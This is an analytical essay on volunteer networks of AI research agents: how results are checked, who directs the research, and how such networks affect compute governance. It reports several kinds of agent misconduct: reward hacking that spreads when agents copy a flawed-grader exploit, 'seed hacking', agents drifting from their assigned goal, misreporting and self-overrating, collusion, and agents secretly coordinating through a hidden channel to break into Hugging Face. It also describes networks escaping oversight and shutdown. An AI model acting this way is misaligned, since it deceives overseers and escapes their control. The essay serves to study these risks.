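In Karpathy's plan for the labs, a swarm of agents tunes small models, and the lab then tries the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. Volunteers with one GPU each can do the first part. The later tests need bigger machines, and without those machines volunteers may collect thousands of small improvements without knowing which are useful. Karpathy also expects every leading lab to adopt the method. If they do, volunteers would compete with labs that run the same loop and can test its results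 at full scale.

The best models and chips also belong to a few firms. In March 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that two or perhaps three labs were becoming an oligopoly with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, also expect the largest companies to stay ahead. These companies can quickly adopt any better way to train across scattered machines. They can also afford components such as ultra-fast memory, which often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

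Kryś and colleagues write about training, but their point about adoption may apply even more strongly to agent research. autoresearch@home publishes its winning scripts, so a lab can read them without having to publish its own findings. An open network could so speed up the whole field without narrowing the gap with the leading companies.

The volunteers also depend on those companies for their agents, which often run on Claude or Codex. The Anthropic policy that Konwinski criticises would be a particular problem for such a network. If a company worsened its model's answers to people working on rival systems without telling them, the volunteers might notice only that their experiments had stopped succeeding.

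### The networks weaken oversight

Compute governance means overseeing AI development by tracking or limiting the chips and computation it needs. Many of its rules and proposals apply only above a certain amount of training compute or hardware. Such thresholds make sense if dangerous systems can come only from large clusters, which are hard to hide because they use so much power and space. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether a well-funded developer could escape these rules by spreading its hardware over many small sites. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose technical governance team studies how governments could prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

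Kryś and colleagues consider a network with many independent contributors. They worry, among other things, that it would spread powerful capabilities to more people, because a group without a data centre could pool its machines and build its own model. Similar methods could help a developer split a large job into pieces that each stay under a reporting threshold.

They also worry about how to stop a model that proves dangerous or that people misuse. When a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, but running the model for many users still takes specialised hardware. That hardware is usually in data centres, so a government can find the owner and order a shutdown. A fully peer-to-peer network might give a government no such target. If some machines drop out, the others can reorganise, add replacements and carry on. In 2025, when Kryś and colleagues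 wrote, no training network was fully decentralised, though some developers were aiming for this.

They do not conclude that governments should suppress decentralised AI. If it stays far behind the leading labs and people develop good enough defences, intervention may be unnecessary. They also list spreading power as one of its possible benefits.

This literature is mostly about training. The closest link to agent research is in another MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). Their agreement would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They acknowledge that new development methods could make the agreement less effective.

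Suppose a rule bans training runs above a certain amount of computation, and a network of agents finds a method that halves the computation needed for a given level of ability. A developer just below the limit can then build a model that previously required nearly twice the permitted amount. No volunteer has broken the rule, because each experiment was far below the limit. Once the finding is public, regulators can't withdraw it. This example applies the MIRI team's concern to volunteers' agents, which their proposal does not single out.

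People who hope that open networks will rival the labs and people who fear that they will escape oversight both expect strangers with ordinary machines to produce important results without anyone's permission. Konwinski values this freedom because it limits the power of a few companies. Kryś and colleagues worry that, without a gatekeeper, there may be nobody to hold accountable and no obvious place to intervene. If the sceptics are right and the networks stay marginal, both the benefits and the risks will be small.

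However, a network can weaken oversight without reaching the frontier, which it would have to do to rival a leading lab. It only has to help people reach a capability that a government wanted to restrict, even if the labs passed it long before. That is why Kryś and colleagues can expect the largest companies to keep their lead and still worry about the spread of capabilities.

### Research agents need institutions

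*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) starts from an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations found a hidden way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days they had formed an organisation that nobody had designed or wanted, in which one agent assigned tasks and others recruited. They had also invented mailboxes and rules for vetoes.

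Asaria and colleagues conclude that any large population of agents will organise itself somehow, so its designers should choose the organisation. They contrast their approach with a swarm, in which agents share an environment but have no institutions. Agents in a swarm duplicate work and tend to follow one another. Duplication is a considerable risk because language models often generate the same ideas. In one study they cite, only about 5% of 4,000 machine-generated research ideas were not duplicates. They also warn that communities which share every result immediately tend to settle on an approach too early, and sometimes on the wrong one. This could be a problem for autoresearch@home, which offers every agent the latest best script as its starting point.

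Telling agents to behave well may not be enough. Asaria and colleagues cite a simulated market in which enforced rules reduced severe collusion between agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while written instructions not to collude made no reliable difference. In their own design, agents compete for grants of computing time under independent review and earn rewards for trying to refute others' results. Agents keep lasting identities and records, so others can see who did what.

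In one reported example of misattribution, an agent looked through the jobs running on shared machines, mistook another group's experiment for its own earlier work, and cited the results. The agent's system had kept the groups' identities separate, but its rules did not cover the machines they shared.

Asaria and colleagues run about ten thousand agents inside one organisation, where a human controls the total computing power. They regard this as the natural point of control because agents could rewrite any rule that exists as text but could not add computing power. In a volunteer network, each volunteer can withdraw a machine, but nobody owns the whole pool or can decide to cut it by half. Ensue could switch off the shared memory of autoresearch@home, which would stop the agents from exchanging results there but leave their GPUs running.

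In *Clarus*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider a setting closer to a volunteer network, in which AI agents, people and laboratories from different organisations work together without knowing one another. They fear that open research could become a "dark forest" in which participants cannot verify who the others are or what they can do, trace how a result came about, or tell who deserves credit for it.

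Clarus, a system from Guo and colleagues, records who carried out each task, what they produced and what evidence supports it. An audit compares the plan with what was done and can bring in a human or reassign the task. Credit depends on these records as well as on what participants claim about themselves. The owner of a dataset or an instrument can grant access for a particular project and receive a log of how the agent used it. Guo and colleagues have tried the system on a controlled exercise in producing a paper, a much easier setting than an open network of strangers.

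Neither group has to settle whether volunteers will ever rival a leading lab, because duplicate work, false claims and disputed credit can arise in small networks as well as large ones. But their approach requires someone with the authority to set the rules and a way to make strangers' agents follow them.

### The questions that divide the views

The disagreements come down to four questions:

1. **Can anyone check the results cheaply?** Karpathy's case depends on this. If checking costs nearly as much as searching, or if agents can improve a score without improving the model, untrusted machines are worth much less. Asaria and colleagues already expect agents to produce work faster than anyone can verify it.

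2. **Who directs the research?** A network spreads power only if its participants have a real say in what it studies. The company that runs the shared memory, the firm that supplies the AI model or the author of the agents' instructions might make the important choices instead.

3. **Can many small experiments advance AI?** The sceptics think that agents will mostly tune settings and that the gains will fade on larger models. Both the hope of rivalling the labs and the fear of losing oversight depend on at least some findings carrying over.

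4. **Do compute rules, or any other levers, reach such a network?** Its experiments may be far too small for rules about large training runs. But volunteers also rely on AI subscriptions, code-hosting sites and the companies that run the networks, and a government might be able to act through those.

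## Can results from strangers' agents be checked?

Karpathy's case for volunteer networks assumes that a result is far easier to check than to find. Whether that is true depends on whether the check must show that a volunteer's machine did some computing, that the score it reported is true, or that the score reflects a real finding and not luck. BOINC could check all three by comparing two machines' answers, but a network of research agents needs a different method for each.

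### Did the machine do the work?

Hyperspace tests its nodes with a puzzle about every 90 seconds. The network picks a random leader, which sends a number to a group of nodes. Each node uses the number to carry out a matrix multiplication, the kind of arithmetic that takes up most of the time in training a language model. The node then publishes a hash that commits it to every row of its answer without revealing any of them. After the node has published the hash, the network chooses some rows at random, and the node must reveal them and prove that they belong to the answer it committed to.

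The order of these steps stops a node from doing only part of the work. A node that has computed only half the rows cannot predict which ones the network will request. If the network requested ten, the node would have all of them about once in a thousand attempts. The other nodes can check the answer without repeating the whole multiplication.

A node that passes has shown that it did this multiplication, which means it has working hardware. But the multiplication is not part of any research, so a node could solve every puzzle and still invent the losses it reports. Hyperspace attaches a disclaimer to its hourly data files: "No statistical significance testing. Interpret the numbers yourself."

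### Is the reported score true?

The obvious way to check a score is to rerun the code. Soon after autoresearch@home launched, Baggio argued that the hard part of this was "already solved", because every result comes with its full source code and a deterministic metric (one that gives the same number on every run).

Ensue could fix the dead links to code in the project's first days. The metric is a bigger problem, because a faster machine fits more training into the five minutes. SkyPilot's *scaling autoresearch* describes an eight-hour session in which one agent had access to 13 H100 GPUs and three faster H200s. The same script scored about 0.005 bits per byte better on an H200 than on an H100. Each training step took about 263 milliseconds on an H200 and about 283 on an H100, so the H200 ran roughly 80 more steps in five minutes.

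That difference is about five times the gain from the agent's best discovery late in the session, a change to one optimizer setting that improved the score by about 0.001. A volunteer who moved an unchanged script from an H100 to an H200 would therefore seem to have made a bigger discovery than the agent did.

Subtracting a fixed amount for each type of GPU would not fully solve this, because the ranking of two scripts can also change from one type to another. In SkyPilot's session, letting the learning rate fall to 3% of its starting value sometimes beat 5% on the H100s but consistently lost on the H200s. Two volunteers with different GPUs could therefore report their scores honestly and disagree about which setting is better.

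Contests for human researchers avoid the problem by requiring the same hardware for every entry. The rules in *record submissions*, a guide for entrants to one such contest, allow ten minutes of training on eight H100s of a specified type. A network that accepts old gaming PCs cannot do this. It could limit training steps instead of minutes, but then a change that made every step slower would not count against the script, and autoresearch is meant to find efficient training. It is more practical to run the old baseline and the new script on the same machine and publish the difference. This doubles the computing time for each check, and a gain measured on a slow machine may still not appear on a fast one. SkyPilot's agent partly addressed this, without being told to, by screening ideas on the H100s and repeating the best two or three on the H200s.

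Anyone who reruns the code also needs their own copy of autoresearch's test file, because volunteers control their own machines and could alter the test. Baggio suggested that volunteers might one day supply a cryptographic proof that a program produced a particular score, so that nobody would have to rerun it. Such a proof would rule out invented scores, but not scores that were good only by luck.

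### The luckiest of 2,300 experiments

Even if every volunteer is honest and has the same GPU, the same script gives a slightly different score each time, because a model starts training from random numbers. Call the standard deviation of these scores s. If the agents in a network try 2,300 changes and none of the changes has any effect, each score is the baseline's true score plus or minus noise, and the network adopts the change with the best score.

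The best of several noisy scores tends to look better than it really is, and the gap grows with the number of tries. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of four useless changes will look about 1.0 standard deviations better than it is, the best of 16 about 1.8, and the best of 2,300 about 3.5.

Chance also produces a series of smaller "improvements" along the way. If no change has any real effect, the first experiment has a one in two chance of beating the baseline's score, the second has a one in three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Over 700 experiments, this adds up to about six new records. In *How I Built Eval Tools for Karpathy's Autoresearch*, Sharon reports six "improvements" after 700 experiments and "zero confidence in any of them". Luck alone would produce about that many, so the count is no evidence that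 the agent found anything. Some of the six may still be real, because many of the agent's changes probably made the model worse and could not have set a record by chance. The 20 improvements that Kahn reports for Karpathy's 700 experiments are far more than luck would produce.

The size of a gain also helps to separate discoveries from noise. SkyPilot's agent lowered the loss from 1.003 to 0.974 and made about three quarters of that progress in the first 200 experiments. In the last 200 or so, gains fell below 0.0001 per experiment. If s, the standard deviation of the noise, were 0.0005, the best of 700 useless changes would look about 0.0016 better than the baseline. Luck could then explain the late optimizer discovery, but little of the total drop of 0.029. If the agent measured the baseline on an H100 and the final script on an H200, about 0.005 of that drop came from the faster GPU rather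 than the agent's changes.

In practice some changes do work, and the winner is usually part luck and part merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the share that is luck. Let t be the standard deviation of the changes' true effects, and let κ be the factor for the number of tries (3.5 for 2,300). The best change's measured gain then overstates its true gain, on average, by

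κ × s² / √(s² + t²).

When t is zero, this reduces to the 3.5s expected when every change is useless. When the true effects vary as much as the noise does, the best of 2,300 changes looks about 5s better than the average change, and half of that difference is luck.

Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions into categories. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a fixed set of questions, and kept the best if it beat the current one. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy on 600 questions it had not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one test, the starting instructions already worked well. Scores on the 16 questions still rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but accuracy on the unused questions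 fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

These experiments are on instructions rather than training scripts, and their 16 questions give a much less precise score than a validation text does. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about autoresearch. However, autoresearch uses the same keep-if-better rule and also uses one test repeatedly.

Once the network adopts a lucky baseline, every agent builds on a useless change and must beat its inflated score. If the record is 3.5s too good, a change that improves the model by 1s will fall 2.5s short on average. It will beat the record in fewer than one in a hundred attempts, so the network will probably discard a real improvement. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but they did not establish how many real improvements the network loses this way.

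### What it costs to rule out luck

The simplest remedy is to rerun a record-setting script several times, each with a fresh seed (the number that determines the random choices in training), and ignore the score that set the record. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) trained seven extra models to see where the variation came from. The starting weights mattered quite a lot, while randomness during the rest of training had little effect, so a rerun with the original seed would reproduce most of the original luck. An agent that can edit the seed could also search for a lucky one, which Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) calls "seed hacking".

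If a checker runs both the old and the new script n times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of s × √(2/n). With eight runs of each, that is half of s. A useless change that once looked 3.5s better will come out close to zero, while a true gain of 2s will stand out. Detecting a gain half as big takes four times as many runs.

People who compete to train small models quickly already work this way. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) tested each idea with a single run, eliminated about a third of them, and then tested most of the others with eight runs. Prime Intellect's agents backed their leading results with eight runs in one case and 31 in another. The contest rules in *modded nanogpt* require enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target at a significance level of p < 0.01, so a script that only just missed the target would pass less than one time in a hundred.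 The rules in *record submissions* set the same level and also require a new record to win by at least 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

These rules work partly because contestants apply them to only a few serious claims. If a network ran the same test on 2,300 useless changes, about 23 would pass.

Fresh seeds do not help if a change works only on the validation text. When thousands of experiments are scored on the same text, some changes may win because they suit its peculiarities. The network then needs a test set that no agent has used to choose between scripts. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instructions on 64 unused questions, which took a tenth of the resources used for the search. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. An open network, even one without a central server, would need a party that everyone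 trusts to keep the test text from the volunteers, because an agent could tune its script to any text it can download.

Rerunning the scripts that claim a record takes a modest amount of extra computing. Suppose that 30 of 2,300 experiments claim a record and that the network runs each of those scripts eight more times. That adds 240 experiments, or about 10%, provided the hardware is the same, so that the network can reuse the runs it made when it confirmed the previous baseline. With 31 runs for each claim, the increase would be about 40%. BOINC's replication adds 100% in its basic form and a few percent in its adaptive form.

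Checking only record-setting results saves work by leaving reported failures unchecked. BOINC compared results whether or not they were interesting. In an agent network, a mistaken report of failure can steer everyone away from a good idea. Prime Intellect found that its agents sometimes tried new optimizers without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, and then abandoned them. The company suspects that some of those optimizers deserved a better trial.

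Karpathy's comparison between a long search and a short check also holds only if the person making a claim has done the search. Someone can invent a result without running anything, but the network needs five minutes of GPU time for the first rerun. That run will expose an invented gain of 10%, but exposing one about the size of the noise may take all eight runs, or 40 minutes. A network could limit the GPU time lost to invented results by running only a few checks for each new volunteer until some of their claims have held up, much as BOINC makes a machine earn trust.

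Better checking will not necessarily speed up the research. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a change, and none reliably beat the simple keep-if-better rule over a whole run. Some did worse because they also rejected real gains. A network might therefore let its agents build on unconfirmed results and run compute-intensive checks only before it announces a discovery. It would also need to remove harmful changes occasionally. Prime Intellect had its agents remove the components of their winning scripts one at a time. A thorough round of this, with some retuning, improved Claude's record by about 20 training steps because some of the additions had been making the script worse.

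### Problems with exact answers

For some problems, luck has little or no effect on the score. On EinsteinArena, the platform that Bianchi and colleagues built for agents run by different people, each mathematical problem comes with a verifier, a Python program that scores submitted solutions. Most verifiers give the same solution the same score on every run, so the best of 2,300 submissions doesn't owe its rank to a lucky run. Agents can download the verifier and test their solutions on their own machines. The server then runs it again in an isolated environment, so the platform doesn't need to trust the scores volunteers report or know who the volunteers are. To take first place, a solution must also beat the current leader by a minimum margin, which varies by problem and keeps rounding differences from changing the ranking.

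EinsteinArena opened on 19 March 2026. By May, its agents had beaten the best previous results on 11 of its 15 problems. The best-known problem is the kissing number in 11 dimensions, which asks how many spheres can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, since six coins fit around a seventh, all touching it. Nobody knows the maximum in 11 dimensions, and the record was 593, set by Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

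The verifier added up the overlaps in a proposed arrangement of 594 spheres, so a valid arrangement would score zero. One agent published an arrangement that scored much closer to zero than earlier ones, and others refined it. An agent called KawaiiCorgi then found a better way to reduce the remaining overlap. It noticed that certain products of the spheres' coordinates were almost whole numbers and made them exactly whole, which produced a provably valid arrangement. The open collaboration had thus added one sphere to the previous best. Its organisers, Bianchi and colleagues, then had agents build on that result and add ten more, reaching 604.

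Other researchers accept the result. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) credits EinsteinArena with raising the record to 604 and notes that another system of agents, the Station, later reported exact arrangements of the same size.

The team had to rebuild even this verifier to work with 80 digits, because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16, too few to distinguish a tiny overlap from none. Bianchi and colleagues say they often had to strengthen verifiers against invalid solutions and numerical errors. The verifier for a problem related to the prime number theorem draws ten million samples, so a high score there is very strong evidence but not a proof.

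A verifier also cannot show whether a result matters. EinsteinArena's agents lowered the best score on a problem about polynomials from 1.34093 to 1.28093, but they improved the record for packing 21 circles into a rectangle only in the seventh decimal place. Both count as new best results. Another AI system has since beaten a third new best result, on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

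### What a proof checker leaves open

Most mathematics consists of proofs, which programs like EinsteinArena's verifiers cannot score. Lean can check proofs if someone writes them in its formal language. Its kernel, a small program, confirms that each step follows from the previous ones. *Distributed Autonomous Research Swarm*, from unsorry, describes a planned network of Claude agents that would add proofs to a shared library, but it reports no results.

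An agent in this design claims a theorem by adding a file to the project's repository, tries to prove it, and checks the proof with the kernel on its own machine. The repository runs the check again before accepting the proof. It rejects proofs that contain unapproved assumptions or the word "sorry", which Lean uses as a placeholder for a missing proof. An agent that can't prove its theorem splits it into smaller ones for others to try. Accepted proofs become available to every agent, and nobody has to trust the volunteer who supplied them.

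Lean's kernel checks the proof but not whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Suppose an agent has to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but it writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes" when translating the statement into Lean. The new statement is trivially true, and the kernel will correctly accept a proof of it.

unsorry would have two agents translate each statement independently into a formal notation. If a program finds that the translations match, one agent rewrites the statement in Lean. If they differ, a person or another agent looks at them. This should catch careless mistakes, but two copies of Claude may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. The step from the notation into Lean could introduce an error too. The plan suggests translating the final version back and comparing it with the original, but makes this optional.

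Agents do not always use a proof checker when they have one. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), researchers released a swarm's work in several scientific fields. All of its Lean proofs came from one prompt and its continuations, in which the researchers asked the agents which results they recommended proving and then told them to prove all of those results. The other results rest on the agents' own notes, calculations and reviews.

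### When agents judge other agents

When no program can decide whether a result is correct, some networks rely on agents' opinions. On Hyperspace, for example, agents score papers out of ten. These scores are useful only if the agents can tell a sound paper from one that merely looks sound.

*PseudoBench* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It asked seven research agents to carry out and write up a project in support of each of 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine. Another AI model graded the papers on their quality, how closely they kept to the claim, and how persuasive they were. Each agent's resistance score was 100 minus the average of these grades, and the highest score was 27.4. The agents almost never refused, and each agent's average time per paper was between 3.5 and 14 minutes.

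The resistance score is a little misleading, because an agent that accepted the claim but wrote a poor paper would also gain points. The agents were also told to support the claim, so the test measures how readily they obey, not what they would conclude on their own. The test did not include reviewing papers, but it does show how easily a volunteer could fill a network with convincing but false papers.

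Agents kept more closely to false claims about physics, engineering and earth science than to those about mathematics or mystical energy. The paper suggests that this is because an agent can test a mathematical claim by calculation, whereas it can build on a physical claim with familiar formulas and has no quick way to refute it.

Agents can also misjudge one another's work for simpler reasons. Prime Intellect asked Claude to compare its own experiments with those of Codex. Claude reported that Codex had never repeated a result with different seeds. Codex had, but it named the files differently and Claude missed them. The company thought Claude generally overrated its own work, though it described these observations as "mostly vibe".

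*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes ClawdLab, another platform for research agents, which tries to base decisions on evidence produced by tools. Agents use outside tools, such as literature searches and data analysis services, through the platform's own server. A participant acting as principal investigator decides whether a task may move forward, and may base that decision only on computational evidence attached to the task.

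This is stricter than a score out of ten, and it can cover fields that have no exact verifier. According to Weidener and colleagues, the remaining weak point is a malicious principal investigator who accepts work without the required evidence. An honest investigator could still make mistakes, because a tool can confirm a calculation's result without showing that it was the right calculation to do.

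### How cheating spreads

Shared memory can spread a way of cheating as efficiently as a discovery. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, describes a 2026 study in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures, to 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents' instructions required genuine proofs and said that any attempt to get around the checks would be rejected. Agents could use a public message board and private messages, and a shared library displayed every submission that the automatic grader accepted.

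After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader. Its submission appeared in the library, others copied the method, and within 27 minutes the swarm had got the remaining 34 problems marked as solved. Of the 100 agents, nine used the flaw readily, five used it after hesitating, 24 refused and protested, and 62 never noticed it.

Some of the agents that hesitated saw false proofs entering the library and concluded that the threat of rejection was a bluff. Others gave up on honest work because each problem left the pool once somebody had "solved" it, so a cheat could take a problem that an honest agent had long been working on. The protesters filed bug reports and posted public warnings, and one went on strike. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody was reading the reports as they came in and the agents had no way to dispute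 a result or remove it from the library.

autoresearch@home could be more exposed to this than DeepMind's swarm. An agent there does not need to decide to copy a cheat, because the best-scoring script automatically becomes its starting point.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined the same process in 17 controlled experiments. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and told them not to cheat. In one experiment with teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

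Agents often copied the cheat even after it was caught. When the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. Vaid also added an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record then cheated too. A network should therefore remove such code from its shared memory, not just label it as rejected.

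Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment, a cheater's example led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But in a separate test where the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid's problems could not be passed honestly, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so cheating is probably less common in ordinary research. How often agents cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. A volunteer network has little control over which models it runs, because its members bring their own agents.

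### Which research is easiest to check?

unsorry ranks types of research by how well they would suit a swarm of agents, and treats the ability to check results in software as the deciding criterion. Formal mathematics comes first, followed by mathematical constructions and algorithms, and then by improvements to open-source software. Protein design, drug discovery and new materials rank lower because they need physical experiments. The table below follows that order and adds small-model training and the analysis of existing data, which unsorry does not rank.

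| Type of research | How to check a result | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal proofs** | Run the proof checker | A theorem that differs from the intended one |
| **Mathematical constructions** | Run an exact verifier | Errors in the verifier; whether a better construction exists |
| **Software improvements** | Run the tests, and time the code on fixed hardware | Bugs that the tests do not cover |
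| **Small-model training** | Repeat the run with fresh seeds, then use an unused test set | Very small gains; effects that depend on the GPU or on model size |
| **Analysis of existing data** | Rerun the analysis and try it on new data | A poor choice of data or method |
| **Laboratory science** | Do the experiment | Nothing can replace the experiment in software |

Trading strategies, which Hyperspace's agents also study, are harder to check than small-model training. Anyone can rerun a strategy on past prices, but if agents test thousands of strategies on the same prices, the best result may be luck. Anyone can check a model for luck by training it again from a fresh seed, but the only clean test of a strategy is to wait for new prices.

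Volunteers would often prefer to support research that is harder to check. According to unsorry, formal mathematics helps people less directly than curing a disease would. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, the agents working on catalysts (substances that speed up chemical reactions) could only propose laboratory experiments, and nobody had carried out any of them by 25 September 2026.

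## Who directs the research?

Volunteer networks favour research that a program can score, so whoever chooses the score decides much of what the network will study. Someone must also decide what standing instructions the agents follow, which experiment comes next, what counts as success, and when to stop. In a BOINC project, scientists make all of these decisions, and volunteers choose only which projects to support. In a network of research agents, several parties make them, including the author of the software, the company that runs the shared memory, the volunteers and the agents.

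### Who makes each decision

Karpathy chose autoresearch's goal and wrote its test. In Karpathy's scheme, the user programs a research organisation by writing program.md and leaves the individual experiments to the agent. According to skills.sh, an online directory of instructions for AI agents, the agent cannot change the user's instructions or the time limit, or install new software packages. The loop has no built-in end, so the user decides when to stop it.

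Autoresearch gives the agent an objective, and the agent has no say in whether it is worth pursuing. The conference organiser AI Engineer calls this "bounded optimization" in *autoresearch and automated experimentation*. An objective defines which outcomes count as better, whereas a research question identifies something that nobody has resolved.

People who join autoresearch@home give up some of the control they would have with autoresearch. The joining prompt in Baggio's launch post, *Autoresearch_at_home* (2026), sends the agent to a page that Ensue wrote, so by default Ensue gives the agent the instructions that an autoresearch user would give through program.md. Volunteers can add their own instructions, but those who only paste the prompt have a role close to a BOINC volunteer's, deciding little more than which agent to use and when to leave.

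researchcloud goes further and has its server give each agent one of four assignments: explore new ideas, improve existing ones, repeat someone's result, or break a problem into parts. The agent still works out the details.

Hyperspace's agents have the most freedom. According to Hyperspace's instructions for agents, each node runs a 30-second decision cycle in which it chooses a field of research as well as the next experiment. But the company chose the fields and the score for each one. It also designed the points scheme, which may influence the agents' choices because the software tries to earn as many points as it can. The company also assigns each agent a character, such as researcher, trader or "hustler", based on the volunteer's hardware.

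| Decision | BOINC project | autoresearch | autoresearch@home | Hyperspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal and score** | Scientists | Karpathy | Ensue, using Karpathy's test | The company |
| **Standing instructions** | Scientists | The user | Ensue, unless the volunteer adds to them | The company |
| **Next experiment** | Scientists | The agent | The agent, from the network's best script | The agent, which also picks the field |
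| **What counts as success** | Scientists | A lower loss | A lower loss than the network's best | A leaderboard score; for papers, other agents' opinions |
| **When to stop** | Scientists; volunteers can leave | The user | Each volunteer, for their own machine | Each volunteer, for their own machine |

In all of these systems, people set the goal. Agents in early 2026 did not seem ready to do this themselves. Researchers at Harvard built ClawInstitute, a platform where agents propose ideas, criticise one another and run computer experiments. In its first test, the researchers asked the agents to find mutations that would improve a protein, then revealed results from existing laboratory experiments round by round. Ada Fang, who co-led the project, says in *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate* (John, 2026) that agents lack the taste to recognise a good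 scientific question. The agents produced nothing useful when they were left to converse without a prompt.

AI Digest had a somewhat better result when it let agents choose their own research. The agents studied themselves and their coordination, and AI Digest considered some of the findings genuine. The choice is understandable because agents can study this subject using only computers, but a volunteer who hoped to support medical research might be disappointed.

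Agents can also change the goal without permission. The chip company Cerebras left an agent running overnight, and by morning it had abandoned the assigned experiment and started one of its own. Drawing on 71 experiments on two problems, the company concludes in *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026) that agents reliably produce real findings when the task is tightly defined but otherwise drift within hours. The test dates from March 2026, and newer models may stay on task longer.

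The decision to stop is easier to take away from the agent. In *Scientist World* (2026), a system in which agents reproduce published papers, a coordinating program chooses which agent acts next and tracks the budget. When the money runs out, the program instructs the agent to finish its current work and start no new jobs.

### One score, one line of search

A single score can narrow the research even when every agent is free to try anything. In autoresearch@home, the agents reportedly settled on one design, a 12-layer model in which three layers that look at nearby text are followed by one that looks further back. Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing reports that a 16-layer version had 84% more parameters but completed 23% fewer training steps and scored worse. The larger model might have scored better with more than five minutes to train, so the time limit helped determine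 the design.

The agents also proposed more than 1,000 ideas about the training data, such as changing its order, but nobody tested them. This may be partly because Autoresearch keeps its data-handling code in the same file as the test, and the rules forbid agents from editing that file.

When the project launched, a reader on Hacker News suspected that the different lines of search would converge as the loss fell. The team replied that agents also look at strategies that did not win. But this may not prevent convergence if every agent has a reason to prefer the leading strategy.

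*SWARMRESEARCH* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) examines why this happens. A long-running agent's conversation history fills up with small refinements to one approach, which makes a change of direction less likely. Autoresearch also keeps only one version of the program, so it discards a promising alternative that does not yet perform as well. Sharing results between agents can also cause problems. In CORAL, a system whose agents share notes, agents abandoned their own directions when they saw that another agent had found a stronger solution, and worked on that one instead.

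In SwarmResearch, a "Shepherd Agent" reads summaries of every attempt and decides which version of the program each new "Search Agent" will start from. Each Search Agent works on a separate copy and sees only the history of its own line of work. Some start with no memory of earlier conversations so that they try something different, while others inherit a predecessor's full history and refine its work. The Shepherd does not prescribe specific ideas, because when it did, the whole search could get stuck on the ideas it favoured.

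Virk and colleagues compared SwarmResearch and CORAL on 15 problems in mathematics, computer systems and programming, with a budget of $50 for each problem. SwarmResearch beat CORAL on ten and matched it on two. The individual wins are weak evidence, because each system attempted each problem only once and some of the differences in mathematics were small. In a separate trial, SwarmResearch, CORAL and autoresearch tried to speed up a language model's output. SwarmResearch made it 4.58 times as fast as the basic version in about 11 hours. After about 12 hours, CORAL had reached 2.26 times and autoresearch 1.80.

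In another test, Virk and colleagues ran agents in parallel without a Shepherd and found that they did better when they could read one another's work than when they worked in isolation. Agents with a Shepherd controlling who saw what did better than the best arrangement of parallel agents on four problems out of five.

A volunteer network could copy this by giving newcomers different starting scripts instead of the current best one. Ensue's shared memory already stores the alternatives. But a person or company would have to run the Shepherd, and would gain influence over every volunteer's research.

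### Agents that form their own teams

AutoScientists, from the Harvard laboratory that built ClawInstitute, is designed to search broadly without a central planner. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, describe a group that normally has nine agents, three to analyse results and propose experiments and six to run them. The agents start without teams. Each one studies the current best program and posts suggestions to a forum, where the others criticise them and point out gaps. After several rounds, the agents divide into teams, each with its own line of research.

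An analyst in each team looks for experiments nobody has tried and adds proposals to a queue. The other agents run the experiments and record the results, and they keep a list of dead ends that every team can read. If a team runs, for example, ten experiments in a row without improvement, the agents reopen the discussion. They can then merge, split or replace teams if the affected teams agree.

The criticism comes before the experiment, when it can still save computing time. In autoresearch@home, an agent can claim an idea without any other agent agreeing that it is good.

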